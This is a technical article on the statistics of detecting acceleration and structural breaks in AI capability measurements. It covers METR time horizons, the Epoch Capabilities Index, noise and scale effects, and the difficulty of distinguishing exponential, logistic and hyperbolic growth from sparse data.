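# Statistical detection of acceleration and structural breaks in AI progress data

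## The data on AI progress and what counts as acceleration

Statistical detection of acceleration in AI progress uses dated measurements of AI models to judge whether the models have begun to improve faster or whether a run of strong results is chance. Most of the methods come from other fields. Econometricians built tests for a change of trend in economic series, called a structural break, and factory statisticians built rules for detecting when a production line drifts. Both are hard to apply to AI progress because the usual series have only a dozen or two usable points, the points arrive at irregular intervals, and the error bar on a single point can cover a year of progress.

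Most of the discussion relies on four kinds of data: task time horizons, capability indices that combine many tests, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and release dates.

### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 software tasks that take humans from a few seconds to about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, but the time it took did not affect the task's length.

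For each model METR fits one logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from 1 down to 0, to the record of successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $p$ is the model's chance of completing it, and $h$ and $\beta$ are parameters fitted to that model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the model's time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. With natural logarithms, a horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta = 1$, the odds of success are $h/t$, which gives four to one on a 15-minute task, one to one on a one-hour task and one to four on a four-hour task. The suite need not contain a task of exactly $h$ minutes, because the estimate of $h$ depends on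 results across all task lengths, including failures on very short tasks and successes on long ones.

Kwa and colleagues computed horizons for frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They estimated the interval with a bootstrap, resampling the task families, tasks and attempts with replacement 10,000 times and measuring how much the doubling time varied.

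METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current version, which has 228 tasks. It initially covered 14 models, all from 2023 or later, and 11 of them set records, or roughly one record a quarter. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data with 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a task's difficulty for an AI does not rise evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it.

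The error bars are wide, and wider for more recent models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. This last interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the pace METR measured from 2023 onwards.

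### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, meaning a standard test with a score, has a short useful life. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good model and a superb one both score 100%, and comparison works only in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

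$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds all the $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ values at once, choosing those that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares a test with each. This matters, because most of the grid is empty: Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

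The formula does not fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so the published ECI sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of exactly 130 and GPT-5 a score of exactly 150. Neither score has an error bar, and other models' error bars tend to widen with distance from those two. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6 with a 90% interval of about ±1 point, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 with an interval of ±3, and the much weaker LLaMA-7B scores 96.0 with an interval from 85.6 to 103.4. The newest scores, which matter most for detecting a recent acceleration, are therefore less certain than those from a year earlier.

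More than 150 models have an ECI score, but Epoch fits its trends only to the 23 that set a record when they came out. Ten are conventional models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Thirteen are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The conventional records rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning records by 14, a difference that Epoch treats as a trend break in 2024. At the reasoning models' rate, a 3-point error equals about two and a half months of progress. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, which includes unpublished benchmarks and models.

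### Efficiency and release dates

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Analysts estimate it indirectly by finding two models of equal ability from different years, comparing the computing power used to train each, and crediting the saving to better methods. If a 2024 model matches a 2022 model with a ninth of the computing power, efficiency has tripled each year. If that ratio could be wrong by a factor of two, which is easy when companies do not publish how much computing power they used, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 2.1-fold to 4.2-fold. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to derive a rate of this kind, which was higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Such estimates typically give one average rate over several years rather than a series of dated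 points, so they can support a claim of acceleration but can hardly show when it began.

Release dates need no test or fitted curve, but the analyst must still choose which date to use. Kwa and colleagues use the day a company first announced the model. Epoch's table gives 25 January 2024 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023. A company can also hold back a finished model, so the date reflects a business decision as much as a technical one. The dates are also unevenly spaced. The gaps between the 13 reasoning records on the ECI averaged 53 days but ranged from 16 to 104.

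### Slopes, jumps and breaks

An invented index with eleven models is enough to define the terms.

| Month | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 102 | 99 | 104 | 111 | 113 | 115 | 112 | 119 | 123 | 127 |

The *frontier series* contains only models that beat every earlier one, so it excludes those from months 5 and 16. The *slope* is the rise per unit of time. Up to month 6, the frontier gains 2 points a quarter, a slope of 8 points a year. Between months 6 and 9 it gains 7 points, 5 more than at the earlier rate, and then returns to 2 a quarter. Those 5 extra points are a *level shift*, a one-off jump after which the old slope resumes. From month 15 onward, the frontier gains 4 points a quarter. Month 15 is a *trend break*, a date at which the slope changes, and the lasting rise from 8 to 16 points a year is an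 *acceleration*. This definition needs a stated scale, because constant percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but curves upward on an ordinary one.

The series can be misleading even without noise. An observer in month 9 sees one large gain and cannot know whether a faster pace will follow. An observer in month 15 who fits a single straight line to the six records to date gets a slope of about 13 points a year, although the only change was the jump.

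### Where the noise comes from

In a review of its modelling decisions, METR (2026) ranked task selection as the largest source of error in its horizons, since a different draw of tasks could often halve or double a result. The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. Most times for the long tasks, where accuracy matters most, are guesses, since people have timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The shape of the fitted curve adds further error. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record was strictly better than the real one, because a few failures on short tasks no longer flattened the curve.

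Errors of this sort affect the slope of a trend less than its level. Multiplying every horizon by the same wrong factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without tilting it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found this pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length could change the slope more. Such an error could arise if stronger professionals took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether they did.

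When models take the same tests, the errors in their horizon estimates are correlated. Kwa and colleagues point out that a suite with too many easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which is why they trust their slope more than any single horizon. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5, the ten together estimate a common level no more precisely than about two independent models would. Recent models also share more of their error because they pass most short tasks, so their horizons depend on the same few long ones. If those tasks happen to suit AI, the newest part of the series bends upward. METR's revision of its suite gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks can matter. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 went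 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed.

Ceilings make this worse. Once a model passes nearly every task, the data set a lower bound on its ability but almost no upper bound, so the upper end of the interval becomes very large. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A new benchmark has the opposite problem because nearly all models fail it at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

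Uneven timing is another problem. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points, and eight more records followed within the next twelve months. A line fitted to such data depends heavily on the isolated early point. Coverage is also incomplete. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

The frontier series introduces its own bias because a record goes to the model with the highest *measured* score, which depends partly on luck. A 90% interval of plus or minus 3.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2. If five equally able models come out with independent errors, the best score will overstate their ability by 2.3 points on average, and with twenty models it will overstate it by 3.7. More frequent releases can therefore raise the frontier by more than a point with no gain in ability, although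 shared errors shrink the effect. Chance also decides near-ties. GPT-5 Pro entered the ECI frontier by 0.29 points, and Claude Opus 5 missed it in July 2026 by 0.89, both well inside the error bars.

Tracking only record-setting models also hides slowdowns, because a quarter without a record adds no data point and a line fitted through the records keeps its old slope. Between 9 June 2026 and Epoch's cut-off on 1 September, no model beat Claude Fable 5, while the fitted trend rose by about 3 points. Analyses of such a series therefore have to count the time between records, including the time since the latest one, as data.

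### The statistical tools

*Least squares*, the standard way to fit a line to points, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Squaring gives points far from the line a large influence on the fit, which is why the jump in the invented series raised the slope from 8 to 13.

The next few tools share another invented example. Model scores are normally distributed around their trend, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The old trend predicts a score of 160 for the next model, a hypothesis of faster progress predicts 163, and the model scores 164.

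The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. A score of 164 is half a standard deviation from the faster trend's prediction and two from the old trend's, so under the bell curve it is 6.5 times more probable if the faster trend holds. How convincing this should be depends on how plausible a speed-up was beforehand.

Calculating a *p-value* requires only the hypothesis of no change. It is the probability, if the old trend still holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which is 0.023 in this example. For real data, Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lay above the long-run horizon trend with p = 0.006. That figure is not the probability that the trend was unchanged. It also doesn't account for repeated testing. An analyst who tests twenty models on an unbroken trend should expect one to fall below 0.05 by chance.

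*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real change. If the faster trend is true, a test with a threshold of p < 0.05 will detect it only 44% of the time from one model. With four models, each expected to lie 3 points above the old trend and with independent errors, the test would detect it 91% of the time. When power is low, failing to detect acceleration is little evidence that none occurred. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but noted that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

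A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so a comparison of fit alone would find breaks everywhere. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) charges for the flexibility:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

Here $n$ is the number of points, $k$ the number of fitted parameters, and $L$ the probability of the data under the best fit. A lower score is better. Epoch's reasoning series has 13 points, so one extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than 3.6 times as probable. A trend break adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the break, so it must make the data more than 13 times as probable. In a least-squares fit, this means reducing the sum of squared errors by about a third.

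The most direct check is *out-of-sample error*, which measures how far off a model's predictions are on data hidden from the fit. METR hid one family of tasks at a time and tried to predict each model's success on it. The logistic curve predicted best with a single $\beta$ for all models, so the separate slopes had been fitting noise. Testing a trend over time means hiding the latest models. Cotra came close to running that test in January 2026 by forecasting the year's horizons in advance, and judged the forecast much too conservative when Opus 4.6 arrived at about 12 hours. Yet extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5, at around five hours, gave a little over six hours for Opus 4.6's release date, which is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6 because the lower end was 5.3 hours.

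## How acceleration depends on the scale of measurement

A test for a change of slope assumes a particular scale for the vertical axis. Researchers choose that scale when they measure AI capability, and the same data can show acceleration on one scale but steady progress or even a slowdown on another.

This follows from a fact about curves. Take any smoothly rising series $y(t)$ and relabel its axis with an increasing function $g$, so that the new score is $z = g(y)$. The models keep their order, because whichever scored higher before still does. The curvature, though, becomes

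$$z'' = g'(y)\,y'' + g''(y)\,(y')^2$$

where one dash marks a slope and two dashes mark how fast the slope is changing. The term with $y''$ carries over the old acceleration, and the other term comes entirely from the relabelling. An analyst who stretches the top of the axis enough can make any rising series curve upward, and one who squeezes it can make the same series level off. Labelling each score with the date on which the frontier reached it gives a perfectly straight line.

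Capability has no agreed unit. If it had one, as length does, most of these relabellings would be wrong. Test results show that one model outperforms another, but not by how much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard problems. A sudden 20-point gain could mean that mathematical ability has begun to improve faster, or that a model learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. A claim that progress has accelerated is therefore incomplete without a scale, because the same data can show progress speeding up in log-odds and slowing down in percentage points.

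### One set of results on three scales

Suppose that every task on an invented benchmark takes people 10 minutes, and that five models come out six months apart.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| Log-odds of success | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Time horizon (minutes) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The horizon calculation assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, roughly the average for software tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Accuracy gains shrink from 15 points to 12, 9 and then 6, while the log-odds rise steadily. The horizon grows by 10 minutes, then 20, 40 and 80, which is an acceleration in minutes but steady growth on a logarithmic axis. The error rate falls by a larger percentage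 each time, first 29%, then 35%, 39% and 41%.

*How to game the METR plot* found something similar in real data. It recovered the familiar straight line of log horizons from only each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope. The essay suggested that the logistic curve might produce the exponential trend almost automatically. In the comments, a METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, and another reader said that the assumption that matters is the use of the logarithm of task length. The second reply seems right, and it implies that the horizon is the accuracy score on a different scale. If task lengths are spread evenly in logarithmic time, each extra point of accuracy multiplies the horizon by about the same factor.

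Some choices of scale barely change a trend. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes time horizons about five times shorter but leaves a similar trend, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper. The assumed slope of success against task length matters more. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, success falls much more steeply with task length than the standard slope of 0.6 implies. When METR applied 0.6 to the overall scores, horizons appeared to grow faster than in a fit to the separate difficulty levels. An error like this multiplies every growth rate by the same factor, so it cannot create a trend break unless the true slope changes as models improve.

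### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Human time looks like a way out, because minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit. METR's formula, however, assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in their reanalysis of METR's data. Their baseline gives every model the same slope, which METR had found to predict best:

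$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is model $j$'s chance of completing a task that takes people $t$ minutes, and $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ is a monotone spline, a flexible piecewise curve that never decreases. All 26 models share one $f$, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had already tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and they did not beat the baseline.

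A fuller version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, to estimate a hidden difficulty for each task. The spline sets the expected difficulty for a task of a given length, and further terms let task families and individual tasks differ from it. This version also accounts for how similar the results of repeated attempts are. If attempts were independent, an AI model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so eight attempts at a task provide much less information than eight independent trials would.

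To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new versions scored better than the baseline in all twelve combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. The gain comes largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The difference is within the margin of error for most individual models.

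The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people fifteen times as long as others. A model with a 3-minute horizon therefore needs only a little more ability to reach 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain in ability because difficulty rises steeply again over that range.

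In a hypothetical example, difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of task length, except in the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, where it rises by a quarter of a unit. If ability grows by a constant four units a year, the horizon doubles every three months below 2 minutes, about every three weeks between 2 and 30 minutes, and every three months again above 30 minutes. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes takes two and a half months, while growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes ten. An analyst whose data stop at 30 minutes would report a dramatic acceleration, even though ability grew at a constant rate. With another year of data, the trend would look like a level shift.

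The real frontier crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025. Those years include the reported acceleration of 2024, but another of Nguyen and Fithian's results largely rules out the flat stretch as its cause in METR's published series. METR's formula is linear in $\log_2 t$, so it cannot follow the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ from their fuller version, these matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale with an $R^2$ of 0.996, visibly better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart is therefore close to a plot of ability in log-odds with the axis labelled in minutes. The flat stretch would produce an apparent speed-up in horizons corrected for it, so an acceleration in the published ones needs another explanation.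 Nguyen and Fithian do not attribute any speed-up to the stretch or dispute METR's exponential trend, but they warn that $f$ could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the present suite.

### Whether two indices share one artefact

A broader objection is that no existing measure has a vertical axis suitable for judging acceleration. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, come closest to a real unit because a given gap always means the same odds of winning. But a model's odds of outscoring another on a maths test don't measure how much more mathematics it can do. Time horizons, measured in minutes, give odd results if treated as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than double the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so that single release would count as more progress than the whole earlier history of AI.

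The spacing of the ECI scale depends on the assumption that all benchmarks share one S-shape, apart from position and steepness. Without that assumption, an analyst could stretch the top of the index and bend each benchmark's curve to compensate, leaving every predicted score unchanged. Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score, so there are probably too few scores to tell similar shapes apart. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, in the sense that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, but adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the reasoning models' 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, whereas METR measured 89 days for models released since 2024. The two scales agree roughly, but not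 well enough to convert a change of slope from one to the other.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best-known evidence of acceleration, dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and finds it consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence if the same artefact of measurement affects both scales. Each scale combines older or shorter tests, many of which need only one step, with newer or longer ones that need many steps of reasoning. A model that becomes more reliable at each step gains more on the multi-step tests. If its chance of getting a step right rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, while its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. The gain is also larger on the ten-step tasks in log-odds, at 1.02 compared with 0.75. A scale that treats both kinds of task alike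 would therefore show an acceleration as the frontier moved from one to the other, even if reliability per step improved at a constant pace. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for much of this effect, but estimating those slopes requires models that score between the floor and the ceiling on both kinds of test. A shared artefact could also arise more simply, if new benchmarks concentrate on the mathematics and coding at which reasoning models excel. An index of general capability would then give more weight to those skills just as reasoning models arrive.

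The evidence for such an artefact is mixed. METR's suite does join two different sets of tasks, 66 very short ones and 162 mostly longer ones. A reader of *How to game the METR plot* removed the short tasks and recalculated how average success falls with task length. The slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling, but the fit became much looser, with $R^2$ falling from 0.83 to 0.51. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also found that horizons measured without the short tasks grew between 2023 and 2025 at a rate within 11% of the full 2019–2025 trend. Both checks make a large distortion of the long-run slope unlikely, but neither tests for a bend in 2024.

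Epoch AI compared four measures and found acceleration in the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics, but not in WeirdML V2. The three that accelerated each combine several sets of tasks, while WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark. A stitching artefact would produce this pattern, but Epoch attributes it to WeirdML's conditions, which recent training has not targeted. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Four measures are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Refitting the ECI on benchmarks that existed before 2024 would be a more direct test, although the newest models may be too close to the maximum score on many of them for it to work.

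### Anchors and kinks

One response is to measure a quantity that already has a unit instead of capability in general. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* questions curves drawn from ordinary benchmark scores but has fewer objections to METR's horizons, which are measured in human time, the profits that AI agents earn, and how much people will pay for a model. Human time has the advantage of covering a huge range. METR (2026) argues that horizons spread over several orders of magnitude can reveal a rate of improvement even when each one is imprecise, but acknowledges that errors in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration of 2025.

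The anchor also has to predict difficulty. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions about videos and found that doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the model's success rate by less than one percentage point, an effect METR could not distinguish from zero, so a "video-length horizon" would mean very little. Even with a good anchor, horizons would eventually curve upward on a logarithmic axis however steadily the underlying ability grew, because a system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon.

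Measuring progress in money is closer to what many people want to know, but sales and prices lag behind the technology and depend on competition and adoption. Price is also a poor measure of how difficult a single task is. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and the success of OpenAI's o1. Progress can be measured in a physical unit, computing power, using the same conversion as efficiency estimates. For the newest models, this means extrapolating older methods well beyond the scale at which developers trained models with them.

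Each anchor makes a claim of acceleration definite, but the claim may then no longer be about capability. A sudden change in slope can be identified without an anchor. Suppose the slope of $y$ jumps from $a$ to $b$ on some date without a jump in $y$ itself. After a smooth relabelling $g(y)$, the slopes before and after that date are $g'(y)a$ and $g'(y)b$, with the same $g'(y)$ in both. The kink therefore stays on the same date, and the ratio $b/a$ is unchanged. A sudden doubling of pace is a doubling on every smooth scale, at least at the moment it happens. However, the right choice of $g$ can remove gradual curvature.

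This lets us check Epoch's two indices against each other. If both were smooth transformations of one underlying capability whose pace changed suddenly once, their kinks should have the same date and the same slope ratio. The reported dates are six months apart, and the ratios are 1.9 and 1.4. The error bars are wide enough that noise could explain these differences, but the change may also have been gradual, or the indices may measure different things.

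A dozen or two data points can rarely distinguish a sudden change in slope from a gradual one spread over several months. In Epoch's comparison, the best fit to the three accelerating measures was two separate straight lines, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Epoch had put METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale before fitting. Several smooth, upward-curving alternatives predicted almost as well, and if one of those is correct, the acceleration does depend on the scale.

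The protection also fails if the axis itself has a kink, as it would where two test suites are joined or at the edge of a flat stretch. Such a kink sits at a particular score, so developers behind the frontier would reach it later and show a speed-up at that score. A real change of pace across the whole field would instead appear at about the same date for all developers, whatever their scores.

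## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The smooth alternatives to a sudden break differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the level rises. The rate stays the same in exponential growth, falls towards zero in logistic growth, and keeps rising in hyperbolic growth until the formula reaches infinity. These curves imply very different futures, but they can look almost identical over the range that AI measurements cover so far.

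### The three equations

Let $y$ be the level of some measure, such as a time horizon in minutes, and $y'$ its rate of change. Exponential growth follows

$$y' = ry, \qquad y = y_0e^{rt}$$

where $y_0$ is the starting level and $r$ the growth rate. The doubling time, $\ln 2/r$, never changes. Logistic growth adds a ceiling $K$:

$$y' = ry\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right), \qquad y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}$$

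The percentage growth rate is now $r(1-y/K)$. It starts close to $r$, falls to $r/2$ at the midpoint date $t_m$, when the level $y$ is $K/2$, and then approaches zero. On a linear axis, the midpoint is also the inflection point, where the curve is steepest.

Hyperbolic growth makes the percentage rate rise with the level:

$$y' = s\,y^{1+B}, \qquad y = \big(sB(t_c-t)\big)^{-1/B}$$

Here $s$ and $B$ are positive constants, and the percentage growth rate is $sy^B$. With $B = 1$, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever $y$ doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. The date at which the curve reaches infinity, $t_c$, is called the singularity. As $B$ approaches zero, the singularity moves further into the future and the curve approaches an exponential.

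### Waves and modes

A technology that reaches its limits may give way to another. The sum of several logistic curves describes such a succession:

$$y(t) = a_0 + \sum_i \frac{a_i}{1+e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

Wave $i$ has ceiling $a_i$, midpoint $m_i$ and a width $w_i$ that sets how long it lasts, and $a_0$ is a starting constant. This formula can approximate all the simpler ones. Suppose a new wave arrives every year, always with the same width and twice the ceiling of the last, and that $a_0$ is zero. Each wave then contributes twice what the previous wave contributed a year earlier, so the total doubles every year for as long as new waves keep coming. Growth is superexponential if the waves come at shrinking intervals, and the total levels off if they stop. An analyst looking at data from before the last wave cannot tell which of these will happen.

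The economist Robin Hanson built a similar sequence out of exponentials. In Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the world economy is a sum of modes such as hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate $r_i$. The growth rate of the total is the average of these rates, weighted by each mode's share $w_i$ of output. Differentiating it gives

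$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{y'}{y}\right) = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the weighted average. The right-hand side is a variance, so it is never negative. A sum of exponentials therefore always curves upward on a logarithmic axis, as a hyperbola does, but it never reaches infinity, and its growth rate cannot exceed that of its fastest mode.

Hanson fitted four exponential growth modes to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. Their doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the average error was 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and put the singularity in 2004. But the four modes needed eight parameters, several more than a hyperbola. Hanson also fitted three modes with a formula that lets each transition be gradual or abrupt. This fit did about as well, with an error of 1.7%, but the industrial mode had an underlying doubling time of 6.3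 years rather than 15.

Hanson then assumed that the next mode would grow faster than the present one by a factor seen in an earlier transition. The three-mode version gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode, while the four-mode version gave a range from under three weeks to four years. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, but their predictions of the next growth rate differed by a factor of up to 160.

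### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling or a singularity

A logistic curve and an exponential that start out together separate at a rate that is easy to calculate. The matching exponential is $Ke^{r(t-t_m)}$, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{logistic}}{\text{exponential}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{r(t-t_m)}} = 1-\frac{y}{K}$$

The logistic curve falls short by exactly the fraction $y/K$. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential.

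METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.48 in natural logarithms. On that scale, a logistic curve falls below its early exponential by $-\ln(1-y/K)$. This gap reaches one standard deviation only when $y$ is 38% of the ceiling $K$, with fewer than one and a half doublings left, and two standard deviations at 62%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the exponential exactly. An analyst who estimates the growth rate $r$ from the same data will mistake part of the slowdown for a lower $r$.

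Four equally able models with independent errors would bring the one-sigma point down to 21% of the ceiling, but horizons from the same task suite share much of their error, so adding models helps less than this. Changes of method can also bend the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A logistic curve at a fifth of its ceiling would fall below an exponential by about as much.

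The ceiling is hard to estimate because early data depend on it only through $Ke^{-rt_m}$. Doubling $K$ and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. METR says it does not fit logistic curves to its horizons partly because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

The date of a singularity is similarly ambiguous. A hyperbola's current growth rate is $1/\big(B(t_c-t)\big)$, so measuring that rate gives only the product of $B$ and the time left. METR's figure for the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. On a hyperbola with that current doubling time, the singularity is 189 days away if $B = 1$, about five years away if $B = 0.1$, and about ten years away if $B = 0.05$.

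Past data can rule out the nearest of these dates. If $B$ were 1, the horizon would have doubled fewer than three times in the previous three years, whereas a steady 131-day doubling time gives more than eight doublings. The hyperbola with $B = 0.1$ is much harder to rule out because, over the same three years, it stays within about 20% of its best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic axis. With fifteen models measured as imprecisely as Mythos Preview, the uncertainty in the estimated bend would be larger than the bend itself. Such data would be compatible with a singularity in five years, in ten, or never. The tests for explosive roots that economists use on financial bubbles avoid this problem because they do not estimate a date.

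### Epidemics and simulated S-curves

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, even with daily counts and a well-understood mechanism. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied Spain's first wave of COVID-19 with a model in which people enter and leave confinement. In the model, a lockdown lowers the exponential growth rate, but cases peak and decline only if the new rate is negative. The curve also bends if the rate stays positive, so a slowdown alone is no evidence of an approaching peak. Fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the forecast was wrong.

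Castro and colleagues isolated the problem better in an experiment with artificial data. They generated error-free case counts from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown failed, and then fitted the model to the growth phase. The range of possible futures still widened rapidly, and the epidemic was under control in 3% of those futures. Their fitting procedure allowed for measurement error of unknown size, which helps explain why the forecast was uncertain even with error-free data. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

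A rule of thumb for logistic curves comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), which reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data, done with Alain Debecker. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) restates the rule with 95% confidence. AI horizon data don't meet the accuracy condition, since the error on Mythos Preview is nearly five times the 10% limit, and nobody knows whether the data cover half of a curve.

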